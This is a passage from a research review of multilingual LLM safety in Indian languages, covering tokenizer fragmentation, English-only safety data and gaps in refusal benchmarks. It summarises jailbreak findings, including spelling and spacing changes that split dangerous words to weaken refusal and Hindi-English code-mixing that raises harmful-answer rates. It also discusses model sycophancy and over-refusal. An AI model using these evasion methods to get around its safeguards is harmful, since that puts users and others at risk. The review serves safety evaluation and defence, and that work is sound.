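The same team's *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports a newer tokenizer that reduces token counts further. It has as many entries as Sarvam-30B's and needs 27% fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in Hindi and 86% fewer in Santali. A developer can also add tokens to an existing model. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), this reduced the average over eight Indian languages from 3.5 tokens per word to 2.2. Both results come from the developers themselves.

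The usual measure of fragmentation is tokenizer fertility, the number of tokens per word. According to Shravan, fertility in Odia is 16.8 for Meta's Llama 3.1, 18.2 for Sarvam-M and 6.8 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with about 1.2 in English. *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025) gives 5.9 for Llama 4 in Tamil and 1.8 for Gemini in Bengali. Fertility somewhat overstates fragmentation in Dravidian languages, since Tamil and Malayalam often put into one word what English expresses in several. Comparing token counts for translations of the same sentence avoids this problem.

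Fragmentation depends on more than the amount of text in a language. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) examined 111 languages with Qwen3's tokenizer and found that a language's script predicted fragmentation better than its resource class. Maithili, which shares the Devanagari script with Hindi, is in the lowest resource class among the scheduled languages, yet GPT-4o's tokenizer needs only 1.76 times as many tokens for it as for English. Odia is two classes higher but needs 5.01 times as many.

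### Why fragmentation might weaken refusal

English safety data contains many requests that use the same few dangerous words and are followed by refusals. Most of these words are one or two tokens long, and a model can learn to associate those tokens with refusing. In Odia, a dangerous word may be split into single bytes that also occur in thousands of harmless words, so the model has to identify the word from the order of the bytes before it can recognise the danger. English safety training does not include those byte sequences.

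Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, found an effect of this kind in English. They made small changes to the spelling or spacing of harmful requests so that the tokenizer split the dangerous words. The models' initial signal to refuse then usually reversed, and about half of the resulting answers were harmful. Changes that altered the tokens without splitting those words had less than half the effect. They also searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately fragmented requests.

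But this experiment changes how familiar the tokens are as well as how many there are. An ordinary English word appears millions of times in training as one token, so its split form is unfamiliar to the model. An Odia word is always split into the same pieces, so a model trained on plenty of Odia text can learn what they mean together. The English result therefore suggests that unfamiliar token sequences weaken refusal, which would make fragmentation most harmful in languages that also have little pretraining text.

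Models usually seem able to recover the meaning of text that the tokenizer has split into fragments, since Aziz and colleagues found that models still detect harm in most low-resource languages. But fragmentation might weaken the harm signal enough to prevent a refusal.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, propose that fragmentation weakens safety training across languages. They tested six models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of what they say. For each prompt, they compared the average probability per token that the model assigned to two replies, one that agreed and one that refused or disagreed. Models agreed more often in languages with higher fertility, and Shah and colleagues call fertility a structural driver of the failure.

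A correlation can't establish cause here, since languages with high fertility also tend to have little training text. The measure is also an average over tokens, so splitting the same reply into different tokens can change its score. Sarvam-M uses Mistral's tokenizer, so its good results in Hindi and similar languages more likely come from its further training in Indian languages than from the specialised tokenizer that the paper partly credits.

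The refusal rates in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* show a similar correlation. Qwen2.5's tokenizer needs 4.4 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English and 5.0 times as many for Bengali, and Qwen2.5-72B refused harmful requests in both languages about as often as in English. For Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, the ratio is 6.1 to 7.0, and refusal was 10 to 16 points lower. Sarvam-M's ratios for all five languages are between 1.8 and 2.3, and its refusal rates hardly varied.

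This fits the fragmentation explanation only if the damage begins somewhere above a ratio of five, because Hindi and Bengali were heavily fragmented without visible harm. Language family or answers being cut off could also explain the lower rates.

### IndicSafe's check for unknown tokens

Some older tokenizers replace every character missing from their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token. This would be a far more serious problem than fragmentation, because the model can't refuse a request based on text that was erased before it reached the model.

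*IndicSafe* checked 5,000 of its prompts and found no unknown tokens in any of its twelve languages. However, it used the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R, two older models for analysing text, rather than those of the ten chatbots it tested. The chatbots' own tokenizers would probably have given the same result, because a byte-level tokenizer can spell out any character in bytes. But the absence of unknown tokens doesn't rule out fragmentation. IndicBERT's tokenizer averaged 1.3 tokens per word on these prompts, while Llama 3.1's uses almost 17 per word in Odia without producing any unknown tokens.

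Fragmentation may also have affected IndicSafe's results through the study's limit of 200 tokens per answer. At Llama 3.1's rates, that is enough for about 160 words of English but only 12 words of Odia. The judge could label an incomplete answer ambiguous, and about a third of the Odia answers from Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which have the same tokenizer, got that label. GPT-4o Mini had room for about 29 Odia words and isn't among the ten highest rates of ambiguous answers. Some of the ambiguous labels in Odia may therefore come from the length limit and not from uncertainty about safety. Rerunning the test with a limit set in words would show how many.

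### What IndicJR's jailbreak rate counts

IndicJR, which Pattnayak and Chowdhuri published in early 2026, tests the effect of script directly. Its 45,216 prompts cover the same twelve scheduled languages as IndicSafe. It gives the prompts to twelve models and sorts their answers by fixed rules, without a judge model.

The prompts are split into two tracks. In the structured track (42,636 prompts), the model must reply in a set format stating whether it complies, refuses or abstains. In the free track (2,580 prompts), it can reply in any form, and the rules check for phrases that signal a refusal. In a human audit of 600 answers, agreement was about 0.68 (kappa).

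Almost 90% of the prompts are harmless tasks based on Wikipedia passages, wrapped in adversarial instructions such as a demand for a conflicting output format. The benchmark counts compliance as a successful jailbreak. In the free track, the rate is between 93% and 100% for every model, and the paper says that jailbreaks succeed universally. This rate measures compliance with harmless tasks, not unsafe responses, so a model that never refuses a harmless task should score 100%.

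The structured track gives lower jailbreak rates, from 51% for GPT-4o to 98% for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The required format seems to cause many refusals. When the harmless tasks came without adversarial wording, Llama 3.3 refused 92% of them in the structured track and none in the free one. Some of the paper's figures also conflict, as a later comparison puts Llama 3.3's structured jailbreak rate at 45%, compared with 98% in the main results.

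Only 1,860 of the prompts are harmful. The free track has 60 of these, five per language, and the models failed to refuse between 12% (GPT-4o) and 21% (Llama 3.3) of them. With so few prompts, GPT-4o's true rate could be from about 6% to 22%. Four of the twelve published rates also don't match any whole number of prompts out of 60, so the figures are doubtful.

The paper reports leakage for the 1,800 harmful prompts in the structured track. Leakage is the share of answers that contain a hidden marker from the prompt or a word from a list of unsafe terms. It was at most 2% for ten models, 12% for Qwen 1.5 and 39% for Sarvam-1. Leakage is only a rough guide to harm, because a word list can miss harmful advice given in ordinary words and can flag a refusal that repeats the request. There are also no English results for comparison.

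### Why IndicJR's rate falls in romanised text

In the structured track, the team compared the wrapped harmless tasks in three forms. The jailbreak rate averaged 75.5% in native script, 48.8% when lines in native and Latin script alternated, and 41.6% in romanised text. The rate fell in every language, most in Urdu (43 points) and least in Tamil (23 points).

Romanised text isn't always split into more tokens than native script, so the rate need not have risen even if fragmentation weakens refusal. Arimbur and colleagues compared about 10,000 Wikipedia passages in each of twelve South Asian languages with romanised versions by native speakers. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the romanised versions of the Indian languages took 25% to 53% as many tokens as the originals. With GPT-4o's, the two counts were usually within 10%. With Sarvam-1's, romanised text took 55% to 86% more tokens in most Indian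 languages.

The fragmentation explanation therefore predicts different results for different models. Sarvam-1 should have become more compliant in romanised text, but its compliance rate stayed almost the same. Qwen 1.5 should have become less compliant if its tokenizer resembles that of Qwen2.5, which needs far fewer tokens for romanised text, but its rate fell by only 1.5 points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 9 points, although its token counts are similar for native and romanised text. Llama 3.1 fits the prediction better, since its tokenizer splits most Indian scripts into bytes and its rate fell by 53 points.

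Correlations across models and languages don't help much either. The change in the jailbreak rate had a correlation of about 0.3 with the change in the share of Latin letters, and about −0.3 with the change in bytes per character. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that it accounts for:

0.3² = 0.09, or 9%

For tokens per character, the most direct measure of fragmentation, the correlation was below 0.1, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Elsewhere, the paper counts tokens by splitting text at spaces, so this measure may not reflect the models' tokenizers. The sign of the first correlation is also unexpected, because the rate fell less where the share of Latin letters rose more, even though romanising the text lowered the rate overall.

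Malformed answers are another possible explanation. In the structured track, an answer that breaks the format counts as an abstention, not a jailbreak. If romanised tasks led the models to produce more malformed answers, the jailbreak rate would fall without any extra refusals.

The paper doesn't report abstentions by script, so whether they explain the fall can't be settled, but the results for individual models offer little support for this explanation. Sarvam-1 and Qwen 1.5 abstained most often, in 85% and 65% of cases, and their rates barely changed. Gemma 2 had the largest fall, 64 points, but abstained in only 12% of cases overall. Abstentions would have to make up at least 64% of its answers to romanised tasks to explain the whole fall. The 256-token length limit also counts against this explanation, since it is more likely to cut off answers in native script.

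It is also unclear how the team counted abstentions. For seven of the twelve models, the jailbreak rate and the abstention rate add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if both were shares of the same answers. If the team excluded abstentions before calculating the jailbreak rate, malformed answers wouldn't lower it directly.

A third possibility is that the models refused because they couldn't make sense of the text. In the audit, models sometimes refused by claiming that the user had provided no usable text when the text was there. The fall would then show over-refusal or confusion in romanised text, not greater safety. The paper mentions one harmful Odia request that several models answered in native script and often refused in romanised form, but it doesn't compare the scripts across the harmful prompts.

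### Hindi and Bengali mixed with English

Romanised Hindi in everyday messages often contains English words, a mixture known as Hinglish. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on harmful requests in English and in versions that kept Hindi or Bengali grammar but took about 40% of their content from English. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged harmful for requests about widely recognised harms.

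| Model | English (Hindi set) | Mixed Hindi-English | English (Bengali set) | Mixed Bengali-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B (Microsoft) | 5.4 | 74.2 | 2.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 73.1 | 20.3 | 64.2 |

On requests about harms specific to Indian culture, such as caste discrimination, the English rates were already much higher, at 75% to 80% for Llama and Mistral in the Hindi set. Mixing raised them to 93% and 86%.

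These increases are larger than most of the gaps measured in Hindi or Bengali alone, but the study's method may explain part of them. Each English rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 74, while none of the mixed rates does, so the English and mixed requests may not have been fully parallel. The study also has no results for the same requests entirely in Hindi or Bengali, so it can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of language or script.

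Banerjee and colleagues also estimated how strongly each word in a request influenced the answer. In one Hindi-English example, the score for a word meaning damage fell from 0.92 in English to 0.33 in the mixed version. Harm-related words lost influence in other requests too. This pattern would appear if the model failed to connect unfamiliar tokens with harm, but also if it knew little Hindi vocabulary.

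Token count is an unlikely cause. In 13,732 social media posts, Arimbur and colleagues found that Hinglish took only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many tokens as its English translation, depending on the tokenizer, partly because the Hinglish posts had 8% more words. Hindi in Devanagari took up to 4.8 times as many. If token count mattered most, models with the older tokenizers should be safer in Hinglish than in Devanagari Hindi.

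Models also have trouble recognising harm in text that mixes languages. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) gave models instructions in romanised Indian languages mixed with English, and most scored below 50% at detecting toxic content. Several open models replied in English more than 98% of the time. The test measures classification, so it doesn't show how often a model would refuse a harmful request written in the same style. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) also includes Hinglish, but it measures stereotypes. It found fewer stereotypes in open models' output in Hinglish than in single languages, and suggests that the models had seen too little Hinglish to learn them.

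### Changing only the tokenizer

No published experiment appears to change only a model's tokenizer and then measure refusal in an Indian language. Such an experiment is difficult because a model learns its weights for one particular vocabulary. Adding Odia tokens requires further training on Odia text, which may itself improve the model's Odia or weaken its refusal. Researchers would therefore have to train a second copy of the model in the same way with the old vocabulary. If the copy with new tokens refused more harmful Odia requests and no more harmless ones, the tokenizer would be the likely reason.

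Comparing models that share a tokenizer is an easier way to test the other causes. Sarvam-M and Mistral Small, the model it is built on, split text identically, so any difference between their refusal rates in Hindi must come from Sarvam AI's further training.

Researchers could also compare languages for which text scarcity and fragmentation predict opposite results. Maithili has less text than Odia, but GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into about a third as many tokens. GPT-4o should therefore refuse fewer harmful requests in Maithili if scarce text is the main cause of weak refusal, and fewer in Odia if fragmentation is. Maithili's closeness to Hindi would complicate the comparison, but lower refusal in Maithili would be strong evidence against fragmentation as the main cause.

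## English-only safety data as a cause

The third proposed cause of the language gap is that developers write most of their safety data in English. A model may read Odia well and tokenize it sensibly, yet never have seen an Odia request followed by a refusal. This cause would be the easiest of the three to remove, because a developer can train a finished model on more safety data without redoing its pretraining or changing its tokenizer. But the language of the safety data matters only if refusal learned from English examples fails to carry over to other languages.

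### Safety data by language

*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving safety, found that most are dominated by English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports that a 2025 version of the review covers 144 datasets, of which 113 (78%) are only in English. That count includes test sets and weights all datasets equally regardless of size, so it doesn't measure the English share of training data. Companies' private safety data may have a different mix of languages.

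A dataset that lists many languages may contain little useful data in some of them. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of published datasets and found that broad claims of coverage often did not hold for individual languages. A dataset with many languages can also omit most of India's scheduled languages. MSafeTemp, which *How I Aligned Your Model* introduced in October 2026, covers 60 languages, but only four of them are scheduled. Hindi and Bengali are in its training data, while Nepali and Urdu are only in its test data.

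IndicAlign-Toxic, which Khan and colleagues released in 2024 with AI4Bharat's other training data, covers more of them. One part comes from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's English collection of conversations with human preference labels. Llama2-70B-Chat flagged about 32,000 of some 169,000 HH-RLHF prompts as toxic. The team translated these into 14 Indian languages and also romanised the translations. The other part, Toxic Matrix, is synthetic.

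The translated prompts therefore leave out at least eight of the 22 scheduled languages. These are probably the eight in the lowest resource class, which include Maithili, Santali and Bodo.

Translating English prompts gives a model examples of refusal in Tamil, but probably few examples of harms specific to Tamil Nadu. The choice of prompts also depended on what Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, recognised as toxic. Poor translation can also be a problem, as *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a finding that naively translated training data reduces performance.

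Public data can also end up in both training and testing. The harmful requests in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* came from IndicAlign, so a model trained on that collection might do better on them than on new requests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses the XSafety test, including its Hindi and Bengali requests, as training data, so a model trained this way needs a different test.

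Sarvam-M refuses at nearly equal rates across languages. This would support the explanation if Sarvam AI had added safety data in Indian languages, but better Indian-language ability from its other training could also have made the rates nearly equal.

### Does English safety training stay tied to English?

Some researchers think English-only safety data largely explains why models refuse harmful requests less reliably in other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found only weak links between harmful requests in African languages and the English refusal signal, though it describes this evidence as correlational. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was much safer in English than in other languages because OpenAI had put most of its safety work into English. They acknowledge some evidence that English safety training generalises, but conclude that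 developers need to work on safety in other languages directly.

The opposing view is that English training generalises wherever a model represents English and the other language in similar ways. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained six models by direct preference optimisation on 24,576 English examples, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the trained models toxic openings in 17 languages and generated 25 short continuations of each. The table shows the percentage of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

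| Model | Before English training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the team used a cheaper training method that adjusted less than 2% of their weights.

To explain the transfer, the team examined mGPT's 196,608 neurons and found 36 that pushed the model towards toxic words. They identified these neurons using English text, but toxic prompts in other languages activated them too, and some promoted words with the same meaning in several languages. English training reduced their activity in every language. Suppressing them without any training cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

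mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Hindi is the only scheduled language that Li and colleagues discuss. To predict such differences between languages, they measured how often they could match a sentence to its English translation by comparing the model's internal representations. Matching accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in mGPT's toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. In three other models, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.78.

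The languages with the weakest transfer, including Hindi, were also among those with the least text in mGPT's pretraining. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the safety data's language from the effect of the amount of pretraining text. English safety data might be enough for a model that represented Hindi and English similarly, but Hindi safety examples become more valuable if scarce pretraining text causes the model to represent the two languages differently.

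Avoiding toxic language is easier than refusing harmful requests. A model can produce fewer insults by suppressing a few groups of words, but it has to understand what the user wants in order to refuse a polite request for help with fraud. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work that found limited transfer for harmful requests. Their automatic toxicity scorer also worked only in languages with at least a moderate amount of text, so their result provides little evidence about Bodo or Santali.

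English training made the models' text somewhat less fluent. It changed the larger BLOOM model's Hindi scores on three multiple-choice tests by less than half a point. But on one of these tests the model scored only 27.5%, where guessing would give 25%, so it had little ability to lose there.

### Adding safety data in Hindi

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, trained a model on safety data in six languages, including Hindi. They took 100 harmful requests in each language from the Aya Red-teaming set, which they had collected from native speakers, and used Cohere's Command R+ to write variations, for a total of 5,457 safety examples, or about 900 per language. GPT-4 chose the better of two answers to each, and the team mixed the results with 30,000 general examples.

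They used this mixture to train an early version of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, with supervised training followed by direct preference optimisation. The number of harmful answers to requests written by native speakers fell by 72.4% in Hindi, 79.0% in Arabic and 32.1% in French. The team suggests that languages with a smaller share of the model's original training data gained the most.

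These are relative reductions, and many harmful answers remained. In a sample from all six languages, GPT-4 labelled 30.8% of the original model's answers harmful and 14.4% of the trained model's. Human annotators labelled 56.7% and 30.5% harmful, respectively. By either measure, the training roughly halved the rate of harmful answers.

The trained model won 71% of comparisons with the original on ordinary writing tasks but became worse at translation. Neither test measures whether it also refused more harmless requests. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement in Hindi came from the Hindi examples, because the model trained on all six languages together.

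### A larger dataset with two untrained Indian languages

MSafeTemp is far larger. It was built by removing the harmful terms from 2,500 English requests, translating the remaining templates and filling the blanks with harmful or harmless terms. Of the original requests, 500 were reserved for testing. The training mixture had about 409,000 safety examples in 44 languages and 1.85 million general examples. Half of the safety examples were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests with helpful answers. Training on this mixture was followed by direct preference optimisation.

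The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus-8B, an openly available Swiss model. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a separate test set. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training.

| Language | In the training data? | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, over-refusal | Apertus, harmful answers | Apertus, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | yes | 20.7 → 1.8 | 1.7 → 5.8 | 6.6 → 1.3 | 17.1 → 9.1 |
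| Bengali | yes | 30.8 → 2.4 | 0.3 → 10.6 | 8.6 → 1.5 | 9.0 → 6.5 |
| Nepali | no | 30.9 → 3.5 | 0.5 → 8.0 | 6.3 → 1.9 | 11.5 → 6.5 |
| Urdu | no | 22.8 → 1.5 | 2.7 → 13.3 | 7.6 → 1.3 | 16.0 → 9.9 |

Harmful answers became rare in all four languages. Llama also refused more harmless requests in each of them, even though its over-refusal rate in English fell from 6.4% to 5.8%. Apertus gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. The over-refusal rates may be overestimates, because safety experts who reviewed a sample of the supposedly harmless requests agreed that only 65% were harmless.

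The drop in harmful answers doesn't depend on the choice of judge. For Llama, the average reduction on a sample of the HarmBench answers was about 14 percentage points with the main judge, and 11 and 17 points with two other models as judges.

The training also reduced the models' general ability. Llama's score fell from 72.0 to 63.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 84.0 to 68.5 on a test of school mathematics. Apertus kept its MMLU score but lost 12 points in mathematics. *How I Aligned Your Model* suggests that the general examples, which made up about three-quarters of the training mix, may have been of poor quality. If so, better general examples would reduce these losses without any change to the safety data.

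The results for Nepali and Urdu suggest that developers may not need safety data in every language. Nepali is related to Hindi and shares its script, while Urdu is very close to Hindi in everyday speech but uses a different script. The Hindi examples may have helped with both, though examples in the other 43 languages could also have helped.

Transfer was less reliable for Hausa and Zulu, which were not in the training data. After training, Apertus still gave harmful answers to 6.9% of requests in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu. In Yoruba and Amharic, which were included, its rates fell from 26.7% and 31.8% to just over 1%. This suggests that examples in the language itself matter more when a model knows little of it, as is likely for Santali. But such examples don't always work. After another model, Olmo-3-7B, was trained on the same data, its rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

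### Varying only the language of the safety data

None of these experiments compares safety data in an Indian language with the same amount in English. Li and colleagues used only English, while the other two teams trained on many languages at once. A better test would start with several copies of one model that has had no safety training, and train each copy on the same examples in a different language. The result could be expressed as

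transfer ratio = reduction in harmful answers from English data / reduction from equal data in the test language

with both reductions measured in the test language. A ratio of 1 for Hindi would mean that English examples work as well as Hindi ones, so the lack of Hindi safety data could not explain a gap. A ratio near 0 would mean that English examples hardly help in Hindi.

Krasnodębska and colleagues came closest to this test. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusal behavior another developer had removed. In each run, they trained a fresh copy on 2,889 examples in one of twelve European languages. Each example contained a harmful request, a refusal marked as the better answer, and a harmful reply. Shen and colleagues had earlier trained models on single languages too, but with unchecked machine translations.

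The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers in the six languages that the team classes as low-resource.

| Test language | Before training | After training in English | After training in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 79.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Czech | 58.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Slovak | 62.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Lithuanian | 41.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Latvian | 53.9 | 6.2 | 8.1 |

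English examples worked about as well as examples in the test language. For Latvian, the transfer ratio is

(53.9 − 6.2) / (53.9 − 8.1) = 1.04

English training gave the lower rate of harmful answers in seven of the eleven other languages. Transfer from other languages to English was much weaker. After training in Latvian, the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests, compared with 0.9% after training in English.

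These results seem to count against English-only safety data as a cause, but they are hard to interpret because Meta had already given the starting model safety training before the other developer removed its refusal behavior. The English examples may have restored a mechanism that already worked in several languages, which would be easier than building one. A language model also wrote new examples in each language instead of translating a single set, so weaker Latvian writing could explain why the Latvian examples helped less.

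The study's larger model, with 70 billion parameters, behaved differently. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers in the same six low-resource languages after training on different mixtures.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

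For the 70B model, training in all twelve languages was clearly better than training in English alone, but it also used twelve times as many examples. The middle row suggests that the extra examples were not the whole reason. Going from one language to six, with six times as much data, reduced the rate of harmful answers by about 4 points, while doubling the data from there and including the low-resource languages nearly eliminated them. For the 8B model, English alone gave the best result of the three. Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that English-only training is insufficient and describe the twelve-language mixture as best for both models, which their own 8B figures contradict.

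English-only training also made the 8B model more likely to answer in the wrong language. The share of answers in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still withholds the harmful content, but it may be of little use to someone who doesn't read English.

All twelve European languages use Latin letters, which none of the scheduled languages uses as its main script, and even Latvian has far more digital text than Santali. There is some evidence of transfer to Bengali. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested a published Llama model trained on this European data and found no harmful answers to MultiJail requests in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, compared with an average rate of 4.3% for the ordinary Llama model. But the preferred answer in every example in the European data is a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse too much,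 which the MultiJail result can't rule out.

Researchers could run a better version of this experiment with IndicAlign-Toxic, since its translated prompts have English originals. They could train one copy of a model on the English versions, another on the Tamil versions and a third on half of each, then test all three on new harmful and harmless requests in both languages. Starting from a model without safety training would show whether English examples can create refusal in Tamil or only restore it. For Santali, they would probably need to translate the examples first.

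### Harms missing from English safety data

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a notice telling Dalit families to keep their children away from the village school. Dalits belong to castes that others once treated as untouchable. The chatbot's English safety data may include many refusals to write racist notices but no examples about caste.

If the model refuses this request in English but writes the notice when asked in Hindi, its refusal behavior has not transferred. Training on Hindi safety data might fix this, and so might pretraining that brings the model's representations of Hindi and English closer together.

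If the model writes the notice in both languages, it has probably not learned to treat this kind of request as harmful. Translating its existing safety data into Hindi would not add the missing example. The developer needs new examples about caste, some of which could be in English. The language gap for this request is zero, so a test that reports only the gap would miss the problem. A similar lack of examples may explain the high English rates that Banerjee and colleagues found for harms specific to Indian culture.

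Aakanksha and colleagues tested whether training on widely recognised harms also helps with local ones. They call a harm global if people in most places would recognise it, and local if recognising it takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. About a third of their Hindi requests concern local harms. They trained separate models on global harms, local harms, and both together. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers across the six languages.

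| Safety data used in training | Requests about local harms | Requests about global harms |
|---|---|---|
| Global harms only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local harms only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training only on global harms reduced harmful answers about local harms by 59% compared with the original model, so a model can apply much of what it learns to harms that aren't in its safety data. Training only on local harms reduced those answers by 71% and also worked better on global harms. Oddly, though, adding local examples to global ones made almost no difference. Some of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the team notes that it may be less accurate on culturally specific ones.

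MSafeTemp includes a narrower test of local knowledge, which replaces a general term in some translated requests with the name of a real local group, institution or event. Most models gave fewer harmful answers to these versions, so local detail doesn't always make a request harder to refuse. But the two versions often exposed different failures, even though the rest of the wording was the same. Of the requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version, only 40% to 45% did so in both.

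A developer who tests only translated requests would therefore miss some failures that involve local names. But the localised requests all began as English ones too, so they can reveal a problem with caste only if one of the English requests could be adapted to involve it.

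## The scheduled languages that safety benchmarks leave out

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri built both IndicSafe and IndicJR, which cover the same twelve scheduled languages. Both benchmarks leave out Assamese, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi. About 54 million people in India named one of these ten as their mother tongue in the 2011 census. Other researchers have included some of the ten in safety tests, but few of those tests involve sending a chatbot harmful requests.

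### Coverage of the 22 languages

Some safety tests send requests to a chatbot and count its refusals or harmful answers. Others test a classifier, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, which a company can run as a filter alongside its chatbot. A classifier's ability to recognise harm in Dogri doesn't show that any chatbot refuses harmful requests in Dogri, so the table below marks the two kinds of test separately.

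Two of the table's columns cover recent Indian projects. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, tests refusal in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, and adds Marathi and Gujarati for multi-turn conversations. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier in 16 scheduled languages.

The "other tests" column includes the 2023 tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the joint test by government institutes and many narrower projects, most of them in Hindi or Bengali. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) translates seven English test sets into eleven languages, including Hindi and Bengali. *PARIKSHA* (2024) measures toxic text from Hindi models, and *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) covers child safety in Hindi and Urdu.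 *Pak3H* (2026) scores how harmful Urdu answers are, and *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) includes Tamil as one of Singapore's languages. *BanglaShield* (2026) and *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) test classifiers in Bengali. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* also lists CultureGuard, a classifier for nine languages, including Hindi.

In the table, R marks a test of chatbots' answers with a separate result for the language. (R) marks a test that included the language but gave no separate result, and C marks a classifier test.

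| Language | *IndicSafe* and IndicJR | Shukla and colleagues | *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* | *IndicSafeEval* | *Inspect India Evals* | Bramhecha and colleagues | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | R | R | R | R | (R) | C | R, C |
| Bengali | R | – | R | R | (R) | C | R, C |
| Marathi | R | R | – | R | (R) | C | (R) |
| Telugu | R | – | R | – | (R) | C | R |
| Tamil | R | – | R | – | (R) | C | R |
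| Gujarati | R | R | – | – | (R) | C | (R) |
| Urdu | R | – | – | – | – | C | R |
| Kannada | R | R | R | – | – | C | – |
| Odia | R | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Malayalam | R | – | – | – | – | C | (R) |
| Punjabi | R | – | – | R | – | C | – |
| Nepali | R | – | – | – | – | C | R |
| Assamese | – | R | – | – | – | C | – |
| Sanskrit | – | – | – | – | – | C | (R) |
| Maithili | – | – | – | – | – | C | – |
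| Dogri | – | – | – | – | – | C | – |
| Konkani | – | – | – | – | – | C | – |
| Santali | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kashmiri | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sindhi | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Manipuri | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Bodo | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Assamese is the only one of the ten with its own refusal results. *Mātṛkā* includes Sanskrit in its mixed-language attack prompts but doesn't report separate results for it. Searching arXiv for the other eight by name turned up no test of refusal in a generally available chatbot. These eight are also the only scheduled languages in the lowest resource class.

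The searches can't prove that nobody has tested these languages, since companies may have run private tests and researchers may have published elsewhere. The systematic review of 50 studies can't rule out such tests either, because the languages named among its search terms are all African.

The table also has no classifier test for Bodo, Kashmiri, Manipuri, Santali or Sindhi, which together have about 20 million speakers, or for Odia, which alone has 37.5 million.

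*Inspect India Evals* covers Assamese, Konkani and Manipuri in a multiple-choice knowledge test. The test could at least show whether models understand these languages, but the scores seem to come from only about five questions per language. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% in English and 60% in Manipuri, surely because the sample is so small.

### Refusal in Assamese

Shukla and colleagues machine-translated 280 English prompts into Assamese and four other Indian languages, and had students fluent in each language correct the translations. Three open models responded to the prompts (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b), and a larger Llama model judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. Half of the prompts came from a set of adversarial attacks, so the resulting rates don't describe plain requests.

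The table gives average percentages for the three models. The last column is what remains after subtracting refusals and harmful answers, assuming no answer counted as both.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
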